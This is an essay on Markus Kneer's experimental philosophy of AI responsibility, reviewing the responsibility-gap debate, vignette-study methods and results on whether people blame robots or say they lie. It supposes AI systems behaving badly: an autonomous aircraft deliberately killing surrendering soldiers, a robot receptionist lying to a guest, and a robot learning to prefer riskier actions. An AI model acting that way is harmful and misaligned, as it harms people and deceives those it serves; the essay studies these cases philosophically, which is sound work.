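# Markus Kneer's case for experimental philosophy in AI ethics and the responsibility-gap debate

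## The responsibility gap and what it assumes about ordinary people

In the ethics of artificial intelligence, a responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it would be unjust to hold anybody morally responsible for it. Philosophers have argued about such gaps since the early 2000s. Some think they are real and dangerous, some think they are real but harmless, and many think there are none. Markus Kneer, who holds the chair for Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Graz, argues that the debate rests partly on untested claims about how ordinary people judge machines. According to the university's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* page, his group combines philosophical argument with empirical methods from the cognitive sciences. The debate concerns both whom people blame and whom it is right to blame, and these questions are easy to confuse.

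### Control and the learning machine

Most of the argument starts from the control principle, which holds that people are to blame only for what was sufficiently under their control. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, illustrate it with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is causally responsible for the damage but not morally responsible, because she does not deserve blame. If she had ignored a mechanic's warning the week before, she would no longer be blameless.

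Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), applied the principle to machines that keep learning while in use. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who is responsible for what. The operator learns from it what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility by using the machine as instructed. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

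Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and steers by those records. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the bad decision drew on data the rover gathered after landing. An elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower raises the same difficulty when it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, yet be unable to predict what the elevator will do on a given morning.

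A neural network stores what it has learned in a large array of numerical weights. Nobody can read these weights as a list of rules, so engineers can only give the network test inputs and observe its outputs. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, often continues during use, so errors are part of how the machine works, and even a better programmer could not have removed them all. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and that giving up such machines is not a realistic option.

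Two of the paper's footnotes deserve more attention than Matthias gives them. In one, he grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as a different point. In the other, he dismisses statistical knowledge, such as that 97% of elevators run close to their best, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But going ahead despite knowing the odds of harm is a common way to deserve blame, and later critics have made this objection.

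### The weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the problem to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the system had reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or sought revenge for destroyed robot comrades. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft itself made the decision.

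The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

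Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who orders fire accepts that risk. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. Punishing the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

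The remaining candidate is the machine, and Sparrow remarks that "we typically baulk at the idea that they could be morally responsible". Sparrow also gives an argument that does not rely on this reaction. To be morally responsible is to be a fit object of punishment, and punishment must make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not make it suffer in a way that could move anyone to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow argues that a robot that did suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would no longer keep moral persons out of danger.

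Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to bear the blame themselves. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. Either no one would answer for the victims' deaths, or an officer would be punished for something beyond the officer's control.

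Kneer and Christen take away the military setting and reduce the reasoning to what they call the Root Argument. In slightly simplified form:

1. Self-learning, autonomous systems cannot bear moral responsibility for their actions.
2. In certain situations, no human being (programmer, user or owner) justly bears moral responsibility for those actions either.
3. Therefore, harmful actions of autonomous systems can open responsibility gaps.

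Both premises are moral claims, though the second also depends on engineering facts about what people can foresee and control. An opinion poll could not refute either one, because the weapon might not deserve blame even if nine in ten people blamed it.

The remark about baulking is a claim about what people think, and it could be false. Sparrow allows that some people may not share the intuition that punishing a machine is impossible. Kneer and Christen go further and cite studies in which people were quite willing to blame robots. These findings do not refute Premise 1, because the argument from suffering does not depend on what people think. But they change the practical worry, which is now that if people readily blame the machine, a human who deserves blame may escape it. That is one form of misplaced blame, and the other is blame that falls on someone or something that does not deserve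 it.

### The wish to punish someone

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher openly brings the psychology into the argument. He in effect adds to the reasoning above the premise that people are retributivists, meaning that when an agent causes harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment. If people want a culprit and nobody deserves punishment, the result is a retribution gap. The added premise is empirical, while the claim that nobody deserves punishment is still moral, and Danaher admits to an "awkward dance" between the two.

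As evidence, Danaher cites the human habit of seeing agency behind events, experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley's finding that people fit punishment to the wrong done, sometimes while saying they care about deterrence. Kneer and Christen call the evidence mixed, since other psychologists have data supporting pro-social accounts of punishment. They also point out that a theory of punishment does not automatically apply to blame.

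Compensating victims is the easier problem. An insurance fund could pay them, or strict liability rules could make companies pay without proof of fault. But money does not satisfy the wish for a culprit. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer, not only fines for their banks.

Danaher sees three consequences. First, people may look for scapegoats, and companies may help them. Some research suggests that people hold humanlike robots more responsible, so a manufacturer could build a humanlike robot to draw blame away from itself. Second, people may lose trust in a legal system that keeps failing to find anyone guilty, and some may turn to vigilantism. Third, repeated harms with no one to blame would give opponents of retributive punishment an opportunity to argue for a system aimed at reducing harm. Whether this third consequence is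 a danger depends on one's view of retribution.

All three are predictions about behaviour, so whether they are right depends on how people actually react. Danaher considers the possibility that people will be content to punish the robot, much as Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. That would satisfy their wish for retribution. A sincere retributivist should still object, because the car did nothing to deserve punishment.

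### Is there a gap at all?

Many philosophers reject premise 2. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that everyday notions of fault can already handle these cases. A company is reckless if it knows its machine carries a substantial risk of harm and releases it anyway, and negligent if it should have known but took too little care. It can be at fault in either way even if nobody foresaw the particular accident. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), uses this to challenge the pessimists to say exactly when a gap occurs and why it would matter. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), likewise hold that such harms are either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators.

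Danaher had already argued that it would be unfair to treat everyone who builds an autonomous machine as reckless, since we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way. He also argued that a large team may spread the blame so thinly that it no longer matches the harm. These arguments seem right against a blanket rule, but they leave open how many real accidents occur despite proper care.

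Sven Nyholm argues instead that people are responsible for what a self-driving car or a military robot does because they start the enterprise it takes part in, supervise it and can stop it, much as a manager is responsible for subordinates. His argument is most convincing when a human is in the loop and must approve each decision, or on the loop and can step in when necessary. It is less convincing when the human is out of the loop and has no control after deployment. Sparrow expected the speed of combat to push armies towards this last arrangement, and Matthias pointed to a program for diagnosing lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, where requiring an expert's check would defeat the purpose.

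Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the problem is having too many responsible people. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would be appalled if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck, because he owes the parents an account of what happened. Kiener infers that a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it. When a self-driving car kills someone, the engineers, testers, regulators and users may all meet that condition. It is impractical to demand an answer from all of them and unjust to single out a few.

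A defender of the gap could accept nearly all of this and reply that the lorry driver is still not to blame, which was the original point. Kiener anticipates this reply and argues that blame may follow if the answers reveal a fault, but that once a fair practice of answering exists, pessimists must explain why anyone needs more blame than that.

The two sides still disagreed in 2025. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on AI, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects to Königs's version of the second claim, arguing that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility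 gaps are and what they should be* (2025), considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into two, one for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control.

Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace the lack of progress to an older disagreement. Some philosophers think that whether an agent is responsible depends on its control and knowledge, and that our reactions at best track this fact. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that responsibility consists in reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Critics answer that a majority could then make young children responsible by resenting them, so Strawson's followers usually add that the reaction must be fitting. Oimann and Tollon found no author who holds Strawson's view and also believes in the gap. The disagreement also affects what a survey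 can show, because Strawson's followers can take people's reactions to machines as evidence about responsibility itself, while the other camp takes them as evidence about people.

### How to read a vignette experiment

Researchers usually study folk judgment, the judgment of people without philosophical training, with vignette experiments. They write a short story in versions that differ in one or more details, assign participants to the versions at random, and ask everyone the same questions. Kneer and Christen, for example, rewrote Sparrow's case with a human pilot in one version and an AI system in the other. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would easily produce, the change to the story is the likely reason.

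Participants often answer on a seven-point scale. In Kneer and Christen's study, 1 meant "not responsible at all" and 7 meant "completely responsible". Researchers then compare the groups' averages. An average near 4, the midpoint, can result from a split between people who answered 1 and people who answered 7, so it also helps to check the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread.

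In an invented example, readers give the human pilot an average of 5 and the machine an average of 4, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The p value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the change of pilot had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p value is not the probability that the finding is a fluke, and it depends heavily on the number of participants. The invented difference gives a p of about 0.12 with 20 people in each group and far below 0.001 with 150.

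Cohen's d measures the size of the difference and does not grow with the sample. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, here (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When a study varies several details at once, researchers tend to report partial eta squared instead. This is the variation in answers that one detail accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no detail explains. The usual marks are 0.01 for a small effect, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large. In the invented example, with two groups of equal size, partial eta squared is about 0.06.

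## Why Kneer wants survey evidence in ethics, and the objections

Suppose a hospital robot that has kept learning on the job gives a patient the wrong dose, and the patient dies. Kneer and Christen divide the debate over responsibility gaps into three questions: the moral question of who, if anyone, deserves blame for the death, the psychological question of whom people such as the family and journalists will in fact blame, and the question for lawmakers of who should pay and whether hospitals may use such robots at all. They complain that philosophers tend to conclude that it makes no sense to blame a machine and then assume that people won't.

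That is a bad inference even if the conclusion is true. People do many things that philosophers think make no sense, and the way to find out whether they blame robots is to ask or watch them. Kneer and Christen add that philosophers' speculation may be "too fragile a foundation to build on" when making policy recommendations.

The idea is part of experimental philosophy, which uses empirical methods, often surveys of non-philosophers, for philosophical purposes. The field took off in the early 2000s, when philosophers began to test claims about what "we" would say about knowledge or intentional action. In 2021 Steven Kraaijeveld proposed extending it to the intuitions and concepts behind arguments about technology. Two years later Kneer and Christen wrote that there was still next to no such work, although there was a small literature on how people judge robots.

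### What the surveys are for

Kneer's papers use survey data in several ways, some of which need more defence than others. The most modest use is to check factual premises, such as Sparrow's remark that we baulk at holding robots responsible or Danaher's claim that people are retributivists. If a survey found that people had no desire to punish anyone when a machine did harm and nobody was at fault, Danaher's retribution gap would disappear, but the responsibility gap would remain because it doesn't depend on what people want.

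Survey data can also help predict misplaced blame, and Kneer and Christen argue that every party to the debate has a reason to care about this. Those who believe in responsibility gaps should worry that the public will blame programmers who took every precaution. Those who deny the gaps think some human is usually at fault, and should worry that the public will shift blame from that person to the robot. Even philosophers who think the benefits of useful machines justify accepting the gaps may have to weigh the injustice of misplaced blame against those benefits.

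Surveys may also help lawmakers write rules that people accept as fair. Kneer and Christen make only part of this argument, in taking seriously Danaher's worry that people will lose trust in courts that keep finding nobody guilty. One can borrow the rest from criminal law, where Paul Robinson and John Darley argued in 1997 that people cooperate more readily with a legal system that assigns punishment roughly as they would. Courts depend on witnesses who come forward and jurors who follow instructions. If they are right, legislators have a practical reason to find out what people consider fair before writing liability rules for robots.

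But public opinion is only one consideration among others. The public might accept a rule that punishes a blameless engineer, but that would not make the rule just. If a fair rule is unpopular, explaining it may be better than changing it.

Finally, surveys can describe an ordinary concept, such as lying. Whether a robot can lie, in the everyday sense of the word, depends a good deal on whether competent speakers apply the word to robots. Lexicographers rely on usage in a similar way to learn what words mean. Survey data are stronger evidence here than anywhere else in Kneer's work. They are weaker evidence about who is blameworthy, because speakers can agree on what "blameworthy" means and all be wrong about whom it applies to.

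### When people expect different things of machines

Much work on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, assumes that a machine should do what a good human would do in its place. Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff challenged this assumption in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025). They use the term "value fork" for cases where people apply different moral standards to humans and machines. For example, when a resource is scarce, people more often think that an AI system should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than that a human should. A designer who copied the standards for humans would then build a machine that many people think acts wrongly.

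The closest thing to published criticism of Kneer by name is about this result. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, object that the value fork "rests on a shaky premise", namely that one can judge what a machine does apart from the human choices behind it. If people kept the programmers in mind, the fork might shrink or vanish.

Chen and Xie gave 1,002 American adults a trolley problem to see what difference a robot's programmers make. A runaway train will kill four miners unless someone switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one. In one version a repairman stands at the switch, and in another an advanced repair robot does. A third version adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. In the fourth, participants judge whether the engineers may program the robot to switch the train.

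| Whom participants judged | Switching is permissible | Should switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

For the engineers, the question was whether they should program the robot to switch.

People's answers did not clearly differ between the repairman and the robot, since the 5.6-point gap on the second question could easily be chance (p = 0.143). Mentioning the programmers made people more reluctant to sacrifice the one miner. When people were asked what the agent should do, support for sacrificing him was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot than for the plain robot (p = 0.008), and 13.4 points lower for the engineers (p = 0.001). Both drops are smaller when measured from the repairman and miss the usual threshold for significance, so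 part of the effect comes from how many people wanted the plain robot to act.

This weakens Kneer and Viehoff's case less than the phrase "shaky premise" suggests. Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff expected no fork in standard trolley cases, where most people favour saving the larger number. An experiment on cases with no fork to begin with cannot show that mentioning the programmers makes forks disappear. Someone would have to test that by repeating the resource cases with the programmers in the story.

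The result is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to derive design rules directly from a survey. Every robot has makers, yet people's judgments about what a robot should do shift when a sentence reminds them of this. Perhaps they object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. Chen and Xie's data don't show which explanation is right. Either way, designers need some basis other than the survey for choosing which version of the story to take guidance from.

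### The court of public opinion

None of these uses requires the public to be right. Kneer and Christen think people are mistaken when they blame a robot, and call it "theoretically uncontroversial" that attributing moral responsibility to autonomous systems makes no sense. They slightly overstate the agreement, since a footnote in their paper mentions Christian List's proposal that AI systems could be responsible agents in the way corporations are.

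Stuart and Kneer made a bolder case in an earlier paper, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), which compared how people blame a human, a company and a robot for the same act. In a section of the January preprint headed "Power to the people", they grant that people's willingness to blame machines would not settle whether machines deserve it, then give sceptics three replies.

One reply is that people may increasingly blame machines even if doing so is a mistake, and that once such blame is common enough, morality and the law will have to deal with it. Stuart and Kneer regard blame as basically social, and say that who deserves it is often "decided in the court of public opinion". Another reply is that designers need to know how people will react to machines, even if those reactions rest on a philosophical error. People who work alongside robots will want to give them feedback, and blame is one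 kind of feedback. The last reply is that philosophers already compare autonomous weapons to child soldiers and AI systems to corporations, so it is worth knowing how people respond to these comparisons. Corporations are a useful test because people readily blame them, although a corporation doesn't obviously have all the mental traits that blame seems to require.

The replies about design and about comparisons are safe, since they require only psychological evidence. The remark about public opinion is ambiguous. Public opinion often decides whom a society *treats* as blameworthy, which has consequences, but it is much less plausible that it decides who *is* blameworthy. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. The sow's guilt had legal significance, but it is hard to believe that she deserved the punishment. Strawson's followers, who tie responsibility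 to our reactions, could defend a more careful version of the remark, but they would still have to explain why resentment of a sow or a robot is fitting.

The introduction to the version published in October 2021 leaves out all three replies. Stuart and Kneer go through the main philosophical accounts of blame and find that robots fit none of them comfortably. On these accounts, blaming someone may mean judging that they showed ill will, feeling indignation towards them or, according to Miranda Fricker, trying to make them feel sorry. Stuart and Kneer then consider whether people who blame robots are making a cognitive error. This introduction is easier to defend than the preprint's boldest sentence, but hard to reconcile with it, because public opinion cannot settle the matter if the public can be wrong about blame.

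### From what people think to whom we ought to blame

No one seems to have published a sustained critique of Kneer's use of surveys in AI ethics. The main objections come from wider debates, and Kneer has answered only some of them in print. A defender has to construct replies to the rest.

The most obvious objection goes back to David Hume, who complained of writers who slide from what is the case to what ought to be. Questionnaires cannot show whom we ought to blame. Kneer and Christen accept this, so they separate the moral question from the psychological one. They answer that practical ethics needs factual premises as well as moral ones. For example, one moral premise might be that we should not adopt a technology that regularly lets guilty people escape blame, unless we add safeguards. We cannot apply this premise to an actual technology until we know whether it does let guilty people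 escape blame regularly.

I think this reply works, but it comes with a cost that is easy to overlook.

Calling blame misplaced requires a moral theory, and the theories disagree. Suppose people give a commander 5 out of 7 for moral responsibility when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. On Sparrow's view that is too much, because the commander did not control the weapon's choice, while on Nyholm's view it may be too little, because the commander was supervising the weapon. A survey can measure the rating, but whether the rating is a problem depends on which theory is right. The only blame that nearly everyone considers misplaced is blame directed at the machine itself.

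Data matter more if the gap is defined differently. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much "robust intuitions" call for. On this definition, a gap can exist even when some people are partly to blame. For example, nearly two hundred people drowned when a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. If a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may want someone to blame, but there is no gap, because there is no robust intuition that anyone should answer for it.

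If intuitions are part of what a gap is, a survey can help show whether one exists. Da Silva doesn't say exactly what makes an intuition robust. If a robust intuition is one that many people share and keep when the details of the story change, vignette experiments are a good way to test for it. But Da Silva adds that the intuitions should plausibly be justified as well, and no survey can establish that. Under Johannes Himmelreich's rival definition, which Da Silva also discusses, a gap doesn't depend on people's reactions. It occurs when a very simple agent does something nobody is responsible for, but a human who did the same thing would be responsible.

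Da Silva also sees a role for intuitions in choosing a theory. Philosophers often seek reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. A theory of responsibility that produces too many gaps may need changing, perhaps by loosening its demand for control. Survey results could then count as evidence about responsibility itself, which is more than Kneer and Christen claim for them. How much the results should count depends on how good the judgments are.

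### Quick answers and trained ones

Antti Kauppinen argued in 2007 that survey answers are the wrong kind of judgment. When philosophers say what "we" would say about a case, they mean what competent speakers would say under good conditions, guided only by what the words mean. A survey answer might reflect haste, or a guess about what the researcher wants to hear. Kauppinen proposes that philosophers talk with people instead, so they can ask what someone meant and whether they still think so.

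This worry is justified for studies of robots, because someone who calls a robot "morally responsible" for a death may only mean that the robot caused it. Kneer and Christen therefore ask about causal responsibility separately. They also exclude participants who fail an attention test or who read the story and answer the first question in under 15 seconds. These checks screen out people who didn't read, but they don't show that the rest thought carefully. In Chen and Xie's study, 89 people answered that switching the train was impermissible and also that the agent should do it. Chen and Xie suggest that these people saw a tragic choice, in which the duty to save lives outweighs the ban on killing without cancelling it. They may be right, but some of the 89 may have been confused, and Kauppinen would want to ask them a follow-up question.

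Kneer's own reply to the demand for reflection is *On Second Thought*, in which he, David Colaço, Joshua Alexander and Edouard Machery ran five studies with more than 1,800 participants. They encouraged some participants to think carefully before answering, and this group's judgments were much the same as those of people who answered in the usual way. The studies did not concern robots, and encouraging people to think carefully is very different from having them discuss a question with a philosopher such as Kauppinen. Still, the studies shift the burden of proof to those who say that reflection would change the results.

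A related objection is that philosophers are trained to judge such cases, and that nobody surveys the public about physics. But ethicists can't check their judgments against measurements as physicists can. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which moral dilemmas appeared swayed professional philosophers about as much as other people. This makes it harder to dismiss lay judgments in favour of expert ones, though training may still make philosophers better at spotting a bad argument.

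The objection matters only for some of Kneer's purposes. Predicting whether the public will excuse a negligent manufacturer requires knowing what people think, even if their judgments are hasty. The quality of those judgments matters much more when they are used in Da Silva's way, as evidence about responsibility.

### Which concept of responsibility should we use?

Another objection, from Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler, is that the dispute over responsibility gaps is largely about what "responsibility" should mean. Gaps look hard to avoid if responsibility requires control over the outcome, but many of them close if supervising the machine is enough. Himmelreich and Köhler think we have some choice about which concept to use, and that we should choose the one that best serves our purposes, such as keeping a record of what people have done or giving them an incentive to take care. This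 approach is called conceptual engineering.

Conceptual engineers hold that most people's use of a concept is no reason to keep using it the same way. For example, even if most people understand democracy as majority rule, we could ask whether a concept that also required some social equality would serve us better. So we may have good reason to replace the ordinary concept of responsibility, even if a survey describes it perfectly.

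Kneer doesn't seem to have answered this, but a defender could reply that whether a concept serves its purpose is partly an empirical matter. If one purpose of holding people responsible is to make engineers careful, then it matters whether a new concept would make them careful, and whether juries and the public would adopt it. An engineered concept that only philosophers use will not change whom anybody blames. Himmelreich and Köhler also say that gaps are troubling partly because most people feel someone should be held responsible when AI does harm, and Kneer wants to test just this kind of claim about what most people feel.

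The defender can't use the survey to choose between the concepts, because finding out whether people tie responsibility to control doesn't settle whether they should.

### Should we trust the wish to punish?

Kraaijeveld, who proposed the experimental philosophy of technology, had also argued in 2020 that the feelings behind the retribution gap deserve little trust. This is a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining where it came from. If people want wrongdoers to suffer because such quick emotional reactions once helped groups cooperate, they would want this whether or not anyone deserved it. The feeling is then poor evidence of what anyone deserves, and it cannot justify punishing someone when a robot does harm and no one is clearly to blame. Kraaijeveld compares such feelings to implicit biases. We may not choose to have them, but we have some control over them and should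 exercise it.

People can still have a feeling after it has been debunked, and most of what Kneer wants to predict depends on their having it. A crowd can ruin an innocent programmer's life even if its reasons for demanding a culprit are bad. Following Kraaijeveld's advice would even require more data, because anyone who hopes to restrain these reactions has to know what triggers them and how much they can change.

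The argument is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the reactions as evidence that a gap exists. Da Silva partly avoids it by distinguishing responsibility gaps from unmet retributive urges. One can think that somebody ought to answer for a death without wanting anybody to suffer for it. But the two attitudes may be hard to tell apart in a survey whose only question is how responsible someone is.

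Kneer and Christen see the opposite danger. People's wish to punish may change more easily than Danaher assumes, and fade as they get used to machines causing harm. People could then stop wanting to punish questionable conduct even where a human could and should be held responsible.

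## Do people think robots can lie and be guilty?

People usually blame someone for a harm because that person meant to cause it, knew it would happen or recklessly ran the risk. These are inculpating mental states, which lawyers call mens rea. Sparrow expected us to baulk at blaming robots, but it is less puzzling that people do so if they see such states in robots too. Kneer explored this explanation in three papers from 2021, two of them with the philosopher Michael Stuart. The participants were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took part more than a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most had probably never had a long conversation with a machine.

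### The lying receptionist

Lying makes a good test case because the ordinary concept refers to the speaker's mind. In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested these three conditions in 1981 and found that the speaker's belief mattered most and actual falsity least. When a speaker meant to deceive someone with a claim she thought was false but was in fact true, 70% of participants still said she was lying.

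In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked whether people apply the word "lie" to robots as they do to humans. A machine can obviously produce a false sentence, but whether it can believe the sentence to be false or intend anything by it is less obvious. Kneer thinks a machine could at least represent a claim as false and have something like a goal, though he is wary of calling these states beliefs and desires.

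Kneer's 333 participants (after exclusions) read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken knows that Mary, the manager, does her paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but says she is not in the hotel. Some participants were told that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. Kneer also varied whether the statement was false. In one version Mary is in her office, and in the other she has just gone out on errands, so what Ken says is accidentally true.

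Participants then said whether Ken lied and whether Ken intended to deceive the guest. Kneer reports the answers about intention as a regression, and the percentages below are converted from it.

| Ken's statement | Human lied | Robot lied | Human intended to deceive | Robot intended to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 92% | 92% | 83% | 85% |
| Accidentally true | 75% | 64% | 97% | 78% |

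When the statement was false, people judged the human and the robot similarly. When it was accidentally true, fewer people said the robot lied than said the human did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). There could still be a real difference, because the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from zero to more than 25 percentage points, with about 70 people in each group.

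People's judgments of the human and the robot differed significantly only on intention. When the statement was accidentally true, people were more willing to say that the human intended to deceive than that the robot did (p < 0.001). The figure for the human is unusually high in this case, while the figure for the robot is only a little lower than when the statement was false.

Fewer than 20% thought that Ken had deceived the guest when the statement was true. Most participants therefore accepted that a robot, like a human, can lie without deceiving anyone. They also blamed the robot and the human about equally (p = 0.599 for the difference), and blamed both less when the statement was true, even though Ken did not know this.

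Kneer takes this to show that the ordinary concept of lying applies to robots just as it does to humans, at least in this setting. The problem is that participants read that Ken "thinks" Mary is in her office, which settles one of the conditions for a lie before they answer any questions. Participants who doubt that robots think may still accept this, because people usually go along with the stories they read.

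The intention to deceive is better evidence because the story never mentions it, so participants had to infer it. About four in five did so for the robot. But this is a short inference once they have accepted that Ken thinks one thing and says the opposite.

### Does the robot really know?

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people mean it when they say that a robot knows something. Their experiment had 513 participants after exclusions. In its story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co., and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. The story says either "Jarvis knows this" or that Jarvis does not. It ends with either a dry season, in which many people fall seriously ill, or a rainy one, in which the fertiliser washes out and nobody falls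 ill.

Their Slippery Slope hypothesis starts from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, it is easier to say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes than to describe its software. On the moderate version, this habit leads people to judge the robot morally without thinking, and they would take back their claims about what it knows if they reflected on them. On the strong version, people come to attribute real knowledge to the robot and will stand by those claims.

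To test whether participants were speaking metaphorically when they said the robot knew something, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again and asked them to rate their agreement with four statements on one screen. The statements were that Jarvis knew about the pollution in advance, that Jarvis "knew" about it in advance (with scare quotes), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If participants had been speaking metaphorically, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They didn't, and the pattern of ratings was much the same for the human, the company and the robot (p = 0.390, partial eta squared 0.004).

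Stuart and Kneer conclude that the strong version fits better, although they had predicted in their preprint that people would deny that the robot "really" knew.

The test rules out one kind of metaphor, but it doesn't solve the problem with the story. Participants who read "Jarvis knows this" and then agree that Jarvis knew show that they understood the text. Stuart and Kneer themselves say that the knowledge ratings could be seen as a successful manipulation check, meaning that participants noticed the difference between the versions, so it is hard to treat the same ratings as a discovery about what people believe about robots.

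In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer consider a related suggestion by the philosopher Susanne Schmetkamp, that we understand robots much as we understand fictional characters. They answer that people would then have opted for the scare quotes. But readers don't need scare quotes for fiction. Anyone who has read *Little Red Riding Hood* will agree that the wolf knew where the grandmother lived, without believing that real wolves can follow directions.

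The blame ratings are more informative, because the story doesn't say how much blame anyone deserves. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame (partial eta squared 0.219), for the robot as well as for the others. When Jarvis knew, average blame was above the midpoint of the scale even for the robot. Someone who found it absurd to blame a machine could have answered 1, whatever the story said about its knowledge.

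Participants judged the robot's action just as wrong as the human's and the company's, but they blamed the robot less than either in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. The experiment supports the claim that many people would blame a robot if it knew that it was causing harm, though somewhat less than they would blame a human. It doesn't show that they think any existing robot knows such things. The preprint concedes that participants may have imagined humanlike machines from the distant future.

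### Less blame when people fall ill

Stuart and Kneer unexpectedly found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. They call this the inverse outcome effect, because people often blame a human more when an act turns out badly. Their preferred explanation is that people look for a human to hold responsible only when harm has occurred, and then play down the machine's guilt.

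The preprint offers two other explanations. People may use blame to change behaviour, and after real harm they would rather change the behaviour of the human behind the machine. Or they may want to make an example of someone, which is pointless with a robot because unplugging it won't deter other robots. Stuart and Kneer also warn that a robot that learns from people's blame could come to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm, if people blame it less when harm occurs.

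The evidence for all this is thin. The drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). The evidence is firmer that the outcome affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the human and the company (p < 0.001). But Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* used a similar story and found no significant effect of the outcome on blame for the robot (p = 0.418). All 347 of its participants judged a robot, compared with only 181 people in the earlier experiment.

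### A more capable robot and its owner

This other experiment mainly varied what the robot can do. In every version, Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. The simplest robot has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. A more capable robot has all these concepts, can converse, and has a "theory of mind", meaning that it forms and tests hypotheses about people's mental states. The most capable robot also has something like emotions. It learns what distress is, for instance, by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor.

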